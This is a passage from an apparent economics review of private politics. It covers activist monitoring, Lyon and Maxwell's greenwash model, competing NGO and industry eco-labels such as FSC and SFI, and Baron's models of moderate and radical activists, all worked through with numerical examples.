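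The number of firms also changes the activist's incentive to monitor more. With 20 retailers, an eleventh check would change nobody's behavior, because it would take 14 to make better wood worthwhile. An activist that added checks one at a time might therefore conclude that monitoring was useless. But if it kept up 14 checks a year for long enough, higher costs would drive some retailers out, and once only 12 were left, eight checks a year would keep them honest. A temporary effort could thus have a lasting effect, although the surviving firms would face less competition.

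The published version of *Watchdogs of the invisible hand* applies its model to developing countries, where some firms have closed under heavier activist pressure and responses have differed across industries. A firm may have closed because responsible production was too expensive, or activists may have targeted firms that were already weak.

### Whether buyers believe the claims and pay for them

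Buyers seem more trusting than Slee's sensible shoppers. *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility* compares third-party certification with companies' own brand claims in an experimental market. Unsupported claims could create a halo effect that led buyers to pay more, even though the sellers had invested no more in responsible production. If real shoppers behave the same way, an activist's reports have to compete with flattering claims that cost firms almost nothing.

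Another experiment suggests that exposing what sellers do may not be enough. *The Economics of Credence Goods* reports on 936 participants in markets where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a doctor or car mechanic does. The researchers varied whether sellers had to provide adequate service, whether they could charge only for what they had provided, and whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Requiring adequate service made the markets work much better. Stopping sellers from charging for work they hadn't done made little difference, although theory predicted that either rule would be enough. These markets had no activist, and customers in such markets care about the service they receive rather than the ethics of how it is produced, so the experiment tests the general theory of credence goods more than Feddersen and Gilligan's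 model.

Certification can also fail in practice. Mahenc and Volle cite warnings from activist groups about illegal logging in China, Peru and Romania by companies that carried the label of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsibly managed forests. Customers who hear such warnings can't inspect the forests themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the certifier or its critics.

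Buyers' beliefs matter less if they are unwilling to pay. Lusk (2018), in *Separating Myth from Reality*, reviews research on food and finds that people say they strongly prefer socially desirable qualities, yet foods with those qualities have low market shares. He attributes much of the gap to surveys, where people can promise to spend money without spending it and like to give respectable answers.

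In the split furniture market, suppose customers who say they would pay up to $45 extra for better wood would really pay at most $9. The responsible retailer's share of the market falls from 60 percent to a third, and its profit falls from $16.2 million to $1 million, less than the ordinary retailer's $4 million. Even a modest certification cost could then make the responsible choice unprofitable. We can't tell from low market shares alone whether buyers don't care or care but don't believe the label.

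Information has a limited effect even on buyers who care and believe it. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) models people who give full weight to the damage their purchases cause. When one of them buys less, the market adjusts and other people buy more. Giving up ten tables saves the wood of only six if it leads others to buy four more. Each person therefore has less reason to hold back, so even these conscientious buyers together consume too much.

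## Selective disclosure when activists may audit: Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash

Firms can also mislead the public with true claims. The cruise line Royal Caribbean once cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress, but only three of its 26 ships had the equipment, all of them in its Alaskan fleet, which faced the strictest law. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as disclosing good results while withholding bad ones, so that the public forms too favourable a view. They built what they believe is the first economic model of it, in which an activist may catch and punish a firm that withholds bad results.

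The activist in this model punishes a firm for concealing a bad result, not for the result itself. Lyon and Maxwell give the example of the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, where activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising. Exxon, which had loudly questioned climate change, attracted less attention. This contrast is slightly exaggerated, since ExxonMobil faced its own boycott at around that time. But managers do seem to worry about this kind of attack. In a 2005 study that Lyon and Maxwell cite, many managers feared that promoting their company's good deeds would look self-serving, and many said they did little or no such promotion.

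### What one good report tells the public

Suppose the furniture retailer buys oak and pine, and investors care whether each comes from well-managed forests. Each wood that does counts as a good result and adds $10 million to the retailer's market value, while a bad result adds nothing. Each wood has an even chance of being good, and the retailer has an even chance of knowing whether it is. The retailer wants its share price to be as high as possible before the truth comes out, perhaps because its managers' pay depends on that price. It can withhold a result but cannot invent one, because outsiders can verify whatever it publishes.

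If nobody audits, the retailer publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Out of 16 such retailers, an average of six will publish one good result and say nothing about the other wood. Four of these six don't know the other result, and two are hiding a bad one. On average, two of the four unknown results will be good, so investors put the chance that the other wood is good at two in six. They value each of the six retailers at $13.3 million.

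The two greenwashers are really worth only $10 million each, so each gains $3.3 million. Investors would value the other four firms at $15 million each if they could be sure that those firms were hiding nothing. Investors in this model value firms correctly on average, so the greenwashers gain entirely at the expense of firms that have disclosed everything they know.

### Which firms go silent

Now suppose an activist investigates any retailer that publishes one good result and nothing else. The activist has a one-in-five chance of proving that the retailer hid a bad result. If it succeeds, it runs a campaign that costs the retailer $15 million, so the expected penalty for greenwash is $3 million. A retailer that publishes nothing faces no penalty because it has made no claim to be good.

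The threat matters only to a retailer with a mixed record, one that knows one result is good and the other is bad. The table shows the value, in millions of dollars, of its three options after the expected penalty. Investors know how likely each retailer's results are to be good and what a retailer of that kind will do.

| Chance that each result is good | Publish both results | Publish only the good one | Publish nothing |
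|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 10 | 16.5 | 17.5 |

Investors already expect the first retailer to have bad results, so it gains very little by hiding one, while a good result pleasantly surprises them. It therefore publishes both good and bad results. Investors assume that the last retailer's wood is good, so it would gain little by announcing a good result and lose a great deal by admitting to a bad one. It does best to stay silent, and investors mostly assume that it doesn't know its results. Only the retailer in the middle still greenwashes.

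If the expected penalty rises to $8 million, the middle retailer publishes both results too. But a retailer with a 70 percent chance of good results, which would have greenwashed when the expected penalty was $3 million, now says nothing. Silence is worth $10.6 million to it, compared with $10 million for publishing both results and $9 million for publishing one. Lyon and Maxwell prove that a higher expected penalty always reduces greenwash, but that it pushes cleaner, less informed firms towards silence and dirtier, better informed ones towards full disclosure.

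The public may therefore learn fewer facts. The higher penalty reduces the number of published results by 15 percent in an industry where every retailer resembles the 70 percent one, but increases it in an industry of 50 percent retailers. So Lyon and Maxwell advise activists to aim campaigns against greenwash at firms likely to have bad results.

Investors can value a firm more accurately when it discloses less. The 70 percent retailer is worth $10 million. Investors value it at $15.4 million, before any penalty, when it greenwashes, and at $10.6 million when it says nothing. Silence is worse for a customer who wants to buy oak from a well-managed forest, because they can no longer find out that this retailer sells it.

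### Making firms track their own results

Silence protects the cleaner retailer because investors think it may not know its own results. If the penalty is high enough to eliminate greenwash, a firm with a mixed record publishes both results when

r < 1 / (2 − θ),

where r is the chance that each result is good and θ (theta) now stands for the chance that the firm knows it. With θ at 0.5, retailers with less than a 67 percent chance of good results disclose fully. With θ at 0.9, the dividing line rises to 91 percent.

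The 70 percent retailer now publishes both results, and investors value it at $10 million. If it said nothing, they would conclude that it was probably hiding something and value it at only $3.8 million.

Companies can raise θ by adopting an environmental management system, a set of procedures that includes measuring their environmental impact, but in the model they have no reason to. A retailer's expected value before it learns anything is the same with or without the system, and a retailer with a bad result would rather have investors think it doesn't know the result. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2000 study that found that many American firms avoided ISO 14001, a standard for such systems, to limit public access to information about their environmental performance.

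This gives governments a reason to require or subsidise tracking even if it does not improve the results. Tracking works best when an activist may also audit. With θ at 0.9 and no audits, the 70 percent retailer would still greenwash, but it would gain only $1.9 million from hiding the bad result instead of $5.4 million.

### Evidence on selective disclosure

Researchers disagree about whether cleaner firms disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell cite two studies in which firms with more toxic emissions relative to sales disclosed more about the environment, and a third in which such firms disclosed less. The model can accommodate both findings because cleaner firms have more good news to publish but are more likely to disclose nothing when the news is mixed. That flexibility makes the model hard to refute unless researchers also measure activist pressure.

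After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space for environmental issues in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny by activists. The spill also made investors see oil companies as riskier, which in the model is a separate reason to disclose fully. A company can fill the extra pages with good news, however, so more coverage does not necessarily mean full disclosure.

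*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) provides clearer evidence of greenwash itself. It compares the reductions in greenhouse gases that companies reported to a voluntary US government registry with the companies' actual emissions. According to Lyon and Maxwell's summary, electric utilities in the program reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose, whereas utilities outside the program reduced theirs. The program's rules let a company report its successful projects and leave out its total emissions.

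The comparison doesn't show that utilities joined to mislead anyone. A growing utility would have rising emissions even if its projects worked. *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan news release on Lyon's later research, reports that growing companies were more likely to greenwash. The registry also provides little evidence about how activists affect disclosure.

More recent voluntary schemes have a similar weakness. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research that uses software to analyse company reports, describes companies that endorsed a set of climate disclosure guidelines without disclosing more as a result. Banks disclosed little about fossil fuels despite large investments in them.

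In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) tested the effect of scrutiny on selective disclosure by 4,750 public companies in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. They measured selective disclosure as the share of relevant environmental indicators a company disclosed minus the share of its environmental damage that those indicators represented. In their example, a railroad discloses 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81 percent, but these account for only 51 percent of the damage, so its score is 0.30.

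More damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse had a selectivity score nearly half a standard deviation lower. This agrees with the model's prediction that firms with poor prospects disclose fully. The number of environmental groups per capita in a company's home country had no detectable effect on the average company, but the difference between damaging and cleaner companies was larger where there were more groups. The pattern was the same for strong civil liberties. The lack of an average effect fits poorly with the model, in which more pressure should reduce greenwash among cleaner firms too, although the number of groups is a crude measure of the threat of a campaign.

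The study also cannot show whether scrutiny makes companies go silent, because a company that discloses everything and one that discloses nothing both score zero. A steelmaker that disclosed only its greenhouse gases, its largest impact, would also get a very low score even though it withheld its other impacts. Marquis and colleagues allow for differences between industries, which should remove part of this problem. Their results hardly changed when they left out the silent companies.

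### Firms that keep quiet about good results

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm stays silent about a good result only if it also has a bad one to hide. Some companies seem to keep quiet even when their record is strong, which researchers call greenhushing. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026), a working paper, offers an explanation in which publicity attracts scrutiny, and even well-managed firms are sometimes condemned when scrutinized.

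Suppose that 80 percent of well-managed firms and 40 percent of badly managed ones would pass scrutiny. A badly managed firm copies the publicity of a well-managed one to avoid revealing that it is badly managed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the well-managed firm's best level of publicity is about 0.03 if the public thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is well managed. It rises to about 0.10 at 35 percent, but falls to 0.01 at 90 percent.

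The paper attributes the final drop to fear of reproach, but its equations suggest that publicity is no longer worth its cost once the public already trusts the firm. In the equations, scrutiny always improves a well-managed firm's reputation on average, but at that point the improvement is very small. Lyon and Maxwell give a similar reason why a clean firm gains little from announcing a success.

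Data on 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022 show the same rise and fall. Companies communicated more as their internal environmental efforts increased, but the most active ones communicated less. This pattern is better evidence that greenhushing exists than that activists cause it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes earlier research in which companies understated their environmental performance because their investors favoured deregulation. Hulbert (2026), in *Sounds of silence*, links American companies' recent silence to fear of attention from President Trump.

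It is also unclear how common greenhushing is. Hulbert reports a study that found it in up to a quarter of firms. The climate consultancy South Pole found a similar share in a survey of more than 1,400 companies, but NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing* warns that nobody independently checked the answers. Some of the quieter companies may have stopped making claims they couldn't support.

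### Lies, mistaken audits and compulsory reports

Lyon and Maxwell rule out lying by assuming that outsiders can verify every disclosure. Real companies sometimes lie. In 2009 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, found products whose makers falsely suggested that a third party had endorsed them. If the furniture retailer could invent good results without risk, investors would ignore its reports, just as Slee's shoppers ignore every shoemaker's ethical claims.

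The activist in the model may fail to discover greenwash, but it never accuses an innocent firm. If it instead treated every retailer that published only one result as a greenwasher, the 70 percent retailer would face the $8 million expected penalty even if it didn't know its other result. Publishing its one good result would leave it with $9 million, while silence would be worth at least $10.6 million, so careless accusations can discourage firms with nothing to hide from publishing good results.

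The activist also follows a fixed rule, and Lyon and Maxwell leave its motives to later research. This omission matters most when the threat of investigation stops all firms from greenwashing. Investigations then find nothing, and an activist that has to pay for them may stop investigating.

Finally, the model assumes that silence is always legal. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* argues that the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive leaves little room for strategic silence because it requires comprehensive disclosure. In the example, the 70 percent retailer prefers silence to full disclosure by only $0.6 million, so an expected fine of $1 million for withholding a known bad result would make it publish both results. But the fine would also give the retailer a new reason not to learn its results, so the law would have to require it to track them as well.

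## Industry labels against NGO labels: Fischer and Lyon's model

A label tells buyers whether a product meets a published standard, so they don't have to read the company's reports. Who writes the standard therefore matters. In 1993 a coalition of NGOs, including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund, founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a forest convention. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association, a trade group, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility.

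Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, model an NGO and an industry association that can each set one standard and award a label to every firm that meets it. Firms differ in how much it costs them to improve. Buyers trust both labels and know exactly what each requires, so any harm from competition between the labels cannot come from deception.

### What each sponsor chooses alone

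Buyers pay a premium for a labelled product. The premium rises with the standard, but by less with each step. A firm adopts the label if

premium > cost per unit of improvement × standard.

A stricter standard gets more improvement from the firms that stay, but it drives out those with the highest costs. Without a label, no firm improves, because buyers could not tell if it did.

The NGO wants the largest total improvement, which is the standard multiplied by the number of firms that meet it. The association wants the largest total profit, so it raises the standard until the extra premium no longer covers the average labelled firm's extra cost. Losing a firm that is about to drop out hardly matters to the association, because that firm gains almost nothing from the label.

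When a stricter standard leads a firm to drop the label, the NGO loses all of that firm's improvement, which gives it a reason to be lenient that the industry association lacks. But the NGO also ignores what improvement costs the firms that stay. Fischer and Lyon prove that, as a result, the NGO sets the stricter standard under a condition that most textbook distributions of cost satisfy.

### Four timber companies

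Suppose a standard can be set at one of four levels, each requiring one more unit of improvement than the last. A labelled timber company earns a premium of $24 million a year at level 1, $42 million at level 2, $54 million at level 3 and $60 million at level 4. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what each company would gain from a label after paying for the improvement.

| Company | Cost per unit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
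|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 34 | 42 | 44 |
| B | 13 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 4 | 2 | −6 | −20 |

On its own, the NGO chooses level 4. Companies A, B and C all adopt its label, for a total improvement of 12 units. The association on its own chooses level 3. The same three companies adopt its label, and their combined gain is $13 million higher than under the NGO's label.

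| Labels available | Who adopts them | Total improvement | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only, level 4 | A, B, C | 12 | $56 million |
| Industry only, level 3 | A, B, C | 9 | $69 million |
| NGO at level 4, industry at level 2 | A takes the NGO's; B, C and D take the industry's | 10 | $76 million |

When both sponsors offer a label, the NGO keeps its standard at level 4 and the association lowers its standard to level 2. Neither would gain by changing its standard. The association is more lenient than it would be alone because company A no longer uses its label and the companies that use it have higher costs.

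Company D, which had done nothing, improves by two units. But companies B and C each fall from four units to two, because they earn more with the easier label. The industry's label therefore adds two units and loses four, leaving the forests worse off even though more companies have a label than before.

Fischer and Lyon show that industry profits are higher with both labels than with the industry label alone, because low-cost firms can still earn the NGO label's larger premium. An industry association therefore has good reason to launch a label whether or not it helps the environment.

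### When a second label helps

Suppose companies B and C had higher costs, of $16 million and $17 million a unit. Only company A would then accept level 4, so an NGO with the only label would settle for level 3 and a total of 9 units. With an industry label at level 2 covering the other three companies, the NGO can return to level 4 for company A, and the total rises to 10 units.

In this case, the association could also offer the strict label and the NGO the easy one. Fischer and Lyon find this reversal in some of their simulations but know of no real example.

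A second label can also leave the total improvement unchanged. In one of their examples, costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 per unit and the premium is ln(1 + *s*), where *s* is the standard. The NGO sets a standard of 9 with or without a rival. The industry association would choose about 2.2 alone but chooses about 1.5 when it competes with the NGO. Competition reduces the NGO's share of firms from 16 to 8 percent, and 42 percent take the industry's label. The improvement lost from firms that switch labels exactly equals the improvement gained from firms that had no label before.

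With other distributions of cost, the NGO may tighten or loosen its standard in response to competition. Whenever it loosened the standard in the simulations, total environmental improvement was smaller than with the NGO's label alone. In one case, where buyers paid a large premium for even modest improvements, the NGO's share of firms fell from 80 to 20 percent. All the other firms took the industry's label, so every firm was certified, but total improvement fell sharply.

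The simulations suggest that a second label helps when a few firms can improve cheaply and most cannot. It does harm when firms have similar costs, or when most can improve cheaply and only a few cannot. Fischer and Lyon infer that competing labels may be useful in a young market, but that merging them may be better once cheaper methods have spread. This inference is plausible but untested. They think researchers could use firm sizes in an industry as a rough guide to costs, but would also need far more data on labels than existed at the time.

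### Labels with several tiers

A sponsor could avoid choosing between strictness and participation by offering more than one grade. LEED, an American label for green buildings, has Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum levels. In *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, Fischer and Lyon (2016) study such labels in a market with two kinds of firm, low-cost and high-cost.

A lower tier gives low-cost firms an easier option, so the sponsor has to weaken the upper tier to keep them in it. In the model, raising the lower standard by one unit reduces the strictest upper standard these firms will accept by one unit. An NGO without a rival therefore offers two tiers only if most firms have high costs and the gap between high and low costs is wide enough.

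Competition from the industry association removes most of the NGO's freedom to set its own standards. If the NGO asks low-cost firms for more than their most profitable level of improvement, the association can attract them by asking for less. The association wants to keep the lower tier very weak so that the upper tier earns a larger premium, but the NGO can offer high-cost firms a stricter lower tier that they prefer. Both sponsors therefore offer the same two tiers, the upper at the most profitable level for low-cost firms and the lower at the most profitable level for high-cost firms. This is the only equilibrium that remains if each sponsor allows for small mistakes by the other.

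In the example of the four timber companies, this is bad for the forests. If every level were on offer, company A would choose level 4, companies B and C level 2, and company D level 1, for a total of 9 units, compared with 12 under the NGO's label alone. In the published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition*, Fischer and Lyon (2019) also conclude that competition protects the environment less than the NGO would alone, even when producers can enter the market.

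The result doesn't fit real labels very well, since many have only one tier and NGOs often ask for more than firms would like. Fischer and Lyon suggest that extra tiers may confuse shoppers or cost too much to run. Where shoppers won't pay a premium, a label may depend on campaigns against companies, and those campaigns need a simple message. The market may also not have reached equilibrium yet, as one index already listed 444 environmental labels.

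The two models also differ in who gains from competition. In the later model, when each sponsor offers a single tier, competition never raises industry profits above what the association's label would earn alone. That model has only two kinds of firm, so the NGO can raise its standard until the low-cost firms gain nothing by choosing its label. In the earlier model, costs vary continuously, so some firms always keep part of the gain.

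### NGOs that compete with each other

NGOs may also compete with each other. British shoppers could choose between PG Tips tea, which carried the Rainforest Alliance's label, the Co-operative's tea, which carried the Fairtrade label, and Typhoo, which carried neither. The Rainforest Alliance's label concerns the effect on forests, while Fairtrade's concerns how the supply chain divides its profits.

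Heyes and Martin (2017), in *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, model labels that address different issues, and they allow new NGOs to enter. Martin (2017) describes the set-up in more detail in *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*. Issues lie around a circle, and each buyer cares most about one issue and less about those further away. A firm can address only one issue, and it needs a label to prove that it has. Each NGO sets its standard to achieve as much as it can on its own issue.

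When the number of NGOs is fixed, competition leads to a race to the top, and each label is stricter than firms would choose if buyers could see their conduct directly. New labels push standards down because NGOs have to make their labels more attractive to firms. With enough labels, the standards approach what firms would have chosen themselves.

Heyes and Martin nevertheless find that in many settings the market ends up with too many labels, each so strict that the last units of improvement cost more than they are worth to society. An NGO that cares only about its issue would not object to that strictness. The contrast with Fischer and Lyon comes largely from the rival's aims, since a profit-seeking industry association has no reason to compete by raising standards.

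*Inefficient NGO labels* (Heyes and Martin, 2018) presents a later model in which an established NGO may narrow the scope of its label to keep competitors out, which leaves society worse off.

### The Forest Stewardship Council and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative

Forestry looks like Fischer and Lyon's usual case, with a strict NGO label and a less strict industry one. By 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares worldwide. The SFI and other labels under the umbrella Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification had certified 232 million. Together they covered about 13 percent of the world's productive forests.

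We can't tell from these totals whether the easier labels helped, because that depends on what would have happened to their 232 million hectares otherwise. If a hectare under an easier label improves half as much as one under the FSC, the easier labels do net harm when more than half of their land would otherwise have gone to the FSC. This assumes that the FSC's standard would have been the same without the easier labels.

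NGOs targeted American companies directly to get them to join the FSC. This failed, although the FSC was widely adopted in Europe. Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006), in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used data on individual firms to examine why. They conclude that American firms chose the SFI because they had hostile relations with NGOs and wanted to keep control over the rules.

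In Fischer and Lyon's model, a firm compares only premiums and costs, so it places no value on controlling the standard. In practice, a company that joins an NGO's label runs the risk that the NGO will tighten the standard later, which is the hold-up problem again. Even a company that could easily meet the strict standard might therefore prefer the industry's label. If company A in the example did so, the total improvement would fall from 10 units to 8.

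Targeting may still have changed what companies did. For example, Boise Cascade's pledge to stop logging in old-growth forests did not depend on its joining the FSC. Sasser and colleagues observe that many firms joined certification schemes to escape pressure from NGOs. By pressuring firms that had no label, the FSC's supporters may have led some of them to join its rival.

The two standards have since moved closer together. Fischer and Lyon cite evidence that the FSC became friendlier to business while the SFI took on more conservation goals. They also cite a study that found the American standards of both labels got stricter between 2008 and 2013, and suggest buyers may have started to demand more. The prediction that competition makes an industry label more lenient could still be right, because the SFI has always had the FSC as a rival and nobody can observe what it would have required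 alone.

The rivalry also extends to building certification. American timber companies support Green Globes, an industry-led competitor to LEED, because it does not require construction wood to be FSC-certified.

### When buyers doubt or confuse the labels

In May 2005 a group of NGOs attacked the SFI in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. They compared an industry measuring its own sustainability to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Fischer and Lyon leave such attacks out of their model, but the example with four companies shows what an attack could achieve.

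An NGO that attacks a rival label needs buyers to remember which label it attacked. Suppose the advertisement makes buyers pay 30 percent less for any improvement that the industry's label certifies. Companies B and C now earn more with the NGO's label and return to it. Company D drops out, and the total rises from 10 units back to 12. But if the advertisement makes buyers equally doubtful of both labels, the strict one becomes too expensive for companies B and C. The association lowers its standard to level 1, which now earns them more than level 2 would, and the total falls to 6.

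Buyers may also trust both labels but be unable to tell them apart. Company A would then earn the same premium with either label and would take the easier one. If the standards stayed at levels 4 and 2, all four companies would improve by two units, for a total of 8. Company A would lose $10 million a year, and the others would lose nothing. The industry as a whole therefore earns less in this example when buyers are confused, although the NGOs' advertisement accused the SFI of trying to blur the public's trust in labels.

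In other models, too, buyers' confusion can reverse the effect of a second label. Fischer and Lyon describe one by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak in which two firms compete and each label is used by only one of them. When buyers understand the labels, adding the second always improves environmental protection. When they can't tell which is stricter, the firms use their prices to signal quality, and the second label reduces protection.

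How confused buyers are depends partly on how hard they try to find out what each label requires. Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2020) model this effort in *But what does it mean?* In the example with four companies, only company A's customers could gain from the effort, because the other three companies meet the same standard whether or not anyone checks.

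## Moderate and radical activists facing the same firms: Baron's models

A certification label is worth more to a company that expects protests without it. Often one group offers the label, or advice on earning it, while another organises the protests. Baron (2012) models the two groups together in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*. A confrontational activist demands a change and threatens a harmful campaign, while a cooperative activist makes no threats and offers firms expertise or public approval.

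Companies seem to recognise these roles. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes a survey in which the publisher GreenBiz asked companies to rate activist groups. The Environmental Defense Fund and the World Wildlife Fund were classed as trusted partners. RAN had average credibility, but GreenBiz put it among "The Uninvited" because its campaigns were effective and aggressive.

### Competing for the moderate's protection

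Baron, Neale and Rao use a simplified version of Baron's model. Suppose a radical's campaign would cost either of two furniture retailers $40 million. A moderate has the staff to work with only one of them, and its endorsement would bring that retailer $5 million. Each retailer offers to improve its practices, the moderate picks one, and the radical targets the other.

The retailer left out loses $40 million. Each is therefore willing to spend up to $45 million on being chosen, and neither wants to be outbid, so both offer

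value of the endorsement + threatened harm.

If the radical could do $60 million of harm, both retailers would offer $65 million. A greater threat gets the moderate better terms because the retailers are buying protection as well as an endorsement, and competition makes them pay full value. The chosen retailer ends up $40 million worse off, the same as the one the radical targets.

This depends on partnerships with moderates being scarce. The World Wildlife Fund's Climate Savers program, for example, works with a single firm in each industry. If the moderate could partner with both retailers, or if a second moderate were looking for a partner, neither retailer would have to outbid the other, and each could bargain for an easier deal. Moderates can therefore undercut each other, and the radical too, by accepting smaller concessions in return for protection.

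In Baron's full model, the moderate chooses a partner based on how the firms would respond to the radical. If they would refuse the radical's demand, the moderate chooses a socially responsible firm over one that cares only about profit, presumably because the responsible firm offers more. The radical then campaigns against the other firm. If the threat is strong enough that both firms would give in, the moderate is indifferent between them. We should therefore observe campaigns against profit-maximising firms and partnerships with responsible ones. A researcher could easily conclude from this pattern that partnerships make firms responsible, when the moderate chose firms that were already responsible.

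### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call a radical's influence on a moderate's success the *radical flank effect*, and have studied it mostly in movements that target governments. They describe how a radical may help a moderate extract more from its opponent, as in Baron's model, or make the moderate seem more reasonable by comparison.

The first depends on whether working with the moderate protects the firm. Suppose there is an even chance that the radical attacks the moderate's partner anyway. With a threat of $40 million, the retailers would then offer $25 million instead of $45 million, and raising the threat to $60 million would add only $10 million to their offers. If the partnership gave no protection, they would offer $5 million for the endorsement, however large the threat.

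In practice, the protection is often incomplete. Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring a paper supplier's promise to preserve forests, but RAN still protested at its stores. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's for nine years, until 2009. During that time the Animal Rights Militia, a far more extreme group, attacked two of the company's restaurants in California. Baron, Neale and Rao argue that the militia's existence made PETA a more attractive partner. It may have made PETA look reasonable, but working with PETA evidently didn't protect McDonald's from the militia. Protection also tends to cover only one issue. Walmart's work with the Environmental Defense Fund did not stop unions from campaigning against it.

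A radical can also hurt the moderate. If the public blames the whole movement for the radical's tactics, the moderate's endorsement loses value and fewer customers join a boycott. Suppose the endorsement's value falls from $5 million to $1 million and the threatened harm from $40 million to $30 million. The retailers' offers then fall from $45 million to $31 million.

For this to happen, the public has to confuse the two groups, or dislike the radical enough to reject the cause. The threat must also depend on public support, as a boycott does. A blockade can stop deliveries even if most people disapprove of it, so an unpopular radical that relies on blockades may still improve the moderate's terms.

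### Why radicals may choose harder targets

The radicals and moderates described so far differ in their tactics. In Baron's 2016 model of the market for activism, both run campaigns, but radicals target harder firms than moderates do. Any activist in the model still expects to gain more from a softer firm, so this result is consistent with the soft-target prediction.

The difference can come from how much an activist gains by winning. A campaign is worth starting only if

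chance of success × value of winning > cost of the campaign.

An activist who values winning twice as much can accept half the chance of success.

In the earlier deterrence example, each retailer had a one-in-four chance of being targeted and could lower a campaign's chance of success by ten percentage points for every $1 million it spent. Now suppose a radical wants twice as large a change as the moderate does, values it twice as much, and would cost a losing retailer $60 million instead of $30 million. The radical will start any campaign with more than a 10 percent chance of success, while the moderate needs more than 20 percent.

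| Campaign's chance of success if the retailer does nothing | Response to a moderate | Response to a radical |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Does nothing, and is safe | Does nothing, and is safe |
| 15% | Does nothing, and is safe | Spends $0.5 million to deter a campaign |
| 50% | Spends $3 million to deter a campaign | Spends $4 million to deter a campaign |
| 90% | Does nothing, and risks a campaign | Spends $8 million to deter a campaign |

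The radical targets the retailer in the second row, which a moderate would leave alone. The softest retailer now changes its practices too, because doing nothing would lose it $13.5 million on average, more than deterrence would cost. Baron likewise finds that radicals are more expensive to deter and lead more firms to regulate themselves.

Larger stakes widen the range of possible targets, but they don't make a hard target better than a soft one. However, firms in this model act before the activist chooses a target. Once the retailers in the last three rows have spent enough to deter the radical, a campaign against any of them has the same 10 percent chance of success, so the radical has no reason to prefer those that were originally softer.

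Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky reverse the soft-target prediction. In their model, the activist does best to disrupt the least vulnerable and most polluting firms, while promising to spare the others in exchange for concessions. This result depends on the activist gaining from the firms it spares. Suppose it can disrupt one of three retailers, which would make concessions worth $40 million, $30 million and $5 million to avoid disruption. Disrupting the softest would leave it with $35 million from the other two, while disrupting the hardest would bring in $70 million, provided that the activist would instead disrupt any retailer that refused to concede. The retailers must also trust the activist to keep its promise, or the hold-up problem returns.

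In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist gains only when its target gives in, so it has no such reason to attack a firm that won't. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which firms activists attacked and what the firms they spared conceded.

### Firms that are too hard to threaten

The retailer in the first row of the table faces no threat from either activist, and Baron finds that such firms maximise their profits. But an activist may still pressure them through the companies they buy from or sell to, as RAN did with Boise Cascade.

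Baron argues that campaigns against supply and distribution chains exposed many more companies to activism. More companies then regulated themselves, and some asked activist groups for help, which moved those groups from confrontation towards cooperation. On this account, today's division of labour between moderates and radicals results partly from earlier threats.

A stronger threat can also lead to fewer campaigns. If each retailer in the table had a one-in-three chance of being chosen by a moderate, instead of one in four, doing nothing would cost the softest retailer an average of $9 million. It would then spend the $7 million needed to deter a campaign, and no retailer would risk one. Outnumbering the activists gives firms some safety, which shrinks as the number of activists grows.

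### An online experiment with two firms and two activists

Baron, Neale and Rao ran an online experiment to measure how people behave in these roles. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used 837 responses. Two imaginary companies, Adcom and Tracker, could identify internet users for advertisers. Tracker earned $100 and had no privacy policy. Adcom earned $90 because it already had a basic one. PrivacyPlus, the moderate, could endorse one company, and the endorsement was worth $20 to that company. The other company would then face a campaign by Stryker, the radical.

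Participants playing the companies made an offer for each of three threats. In theory, they should have offered $50 when the threatened harm was $30, $65 when it was $45 and $72 when it was $52. Their average offers were $8 to $14 lower than predicted, but they rose with the harm.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The three threats appeared in ascending order, and Baron, Neale and Rao excluded anyone who lowered an offer as the harm increased, reasoning that these participants had probably misunderstood the game. The exclusion made a falling average impossible, though participants could still have left their offers unchanged.

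The low offers fit a version of the model in which companies don't know which of them the moderate prefers. In that version, a higher offer doesn't guarantee that the moderate will choose the company, so companies have less reason to make one. Participants may also have been cautious because bidding too much would reduce their earnings.

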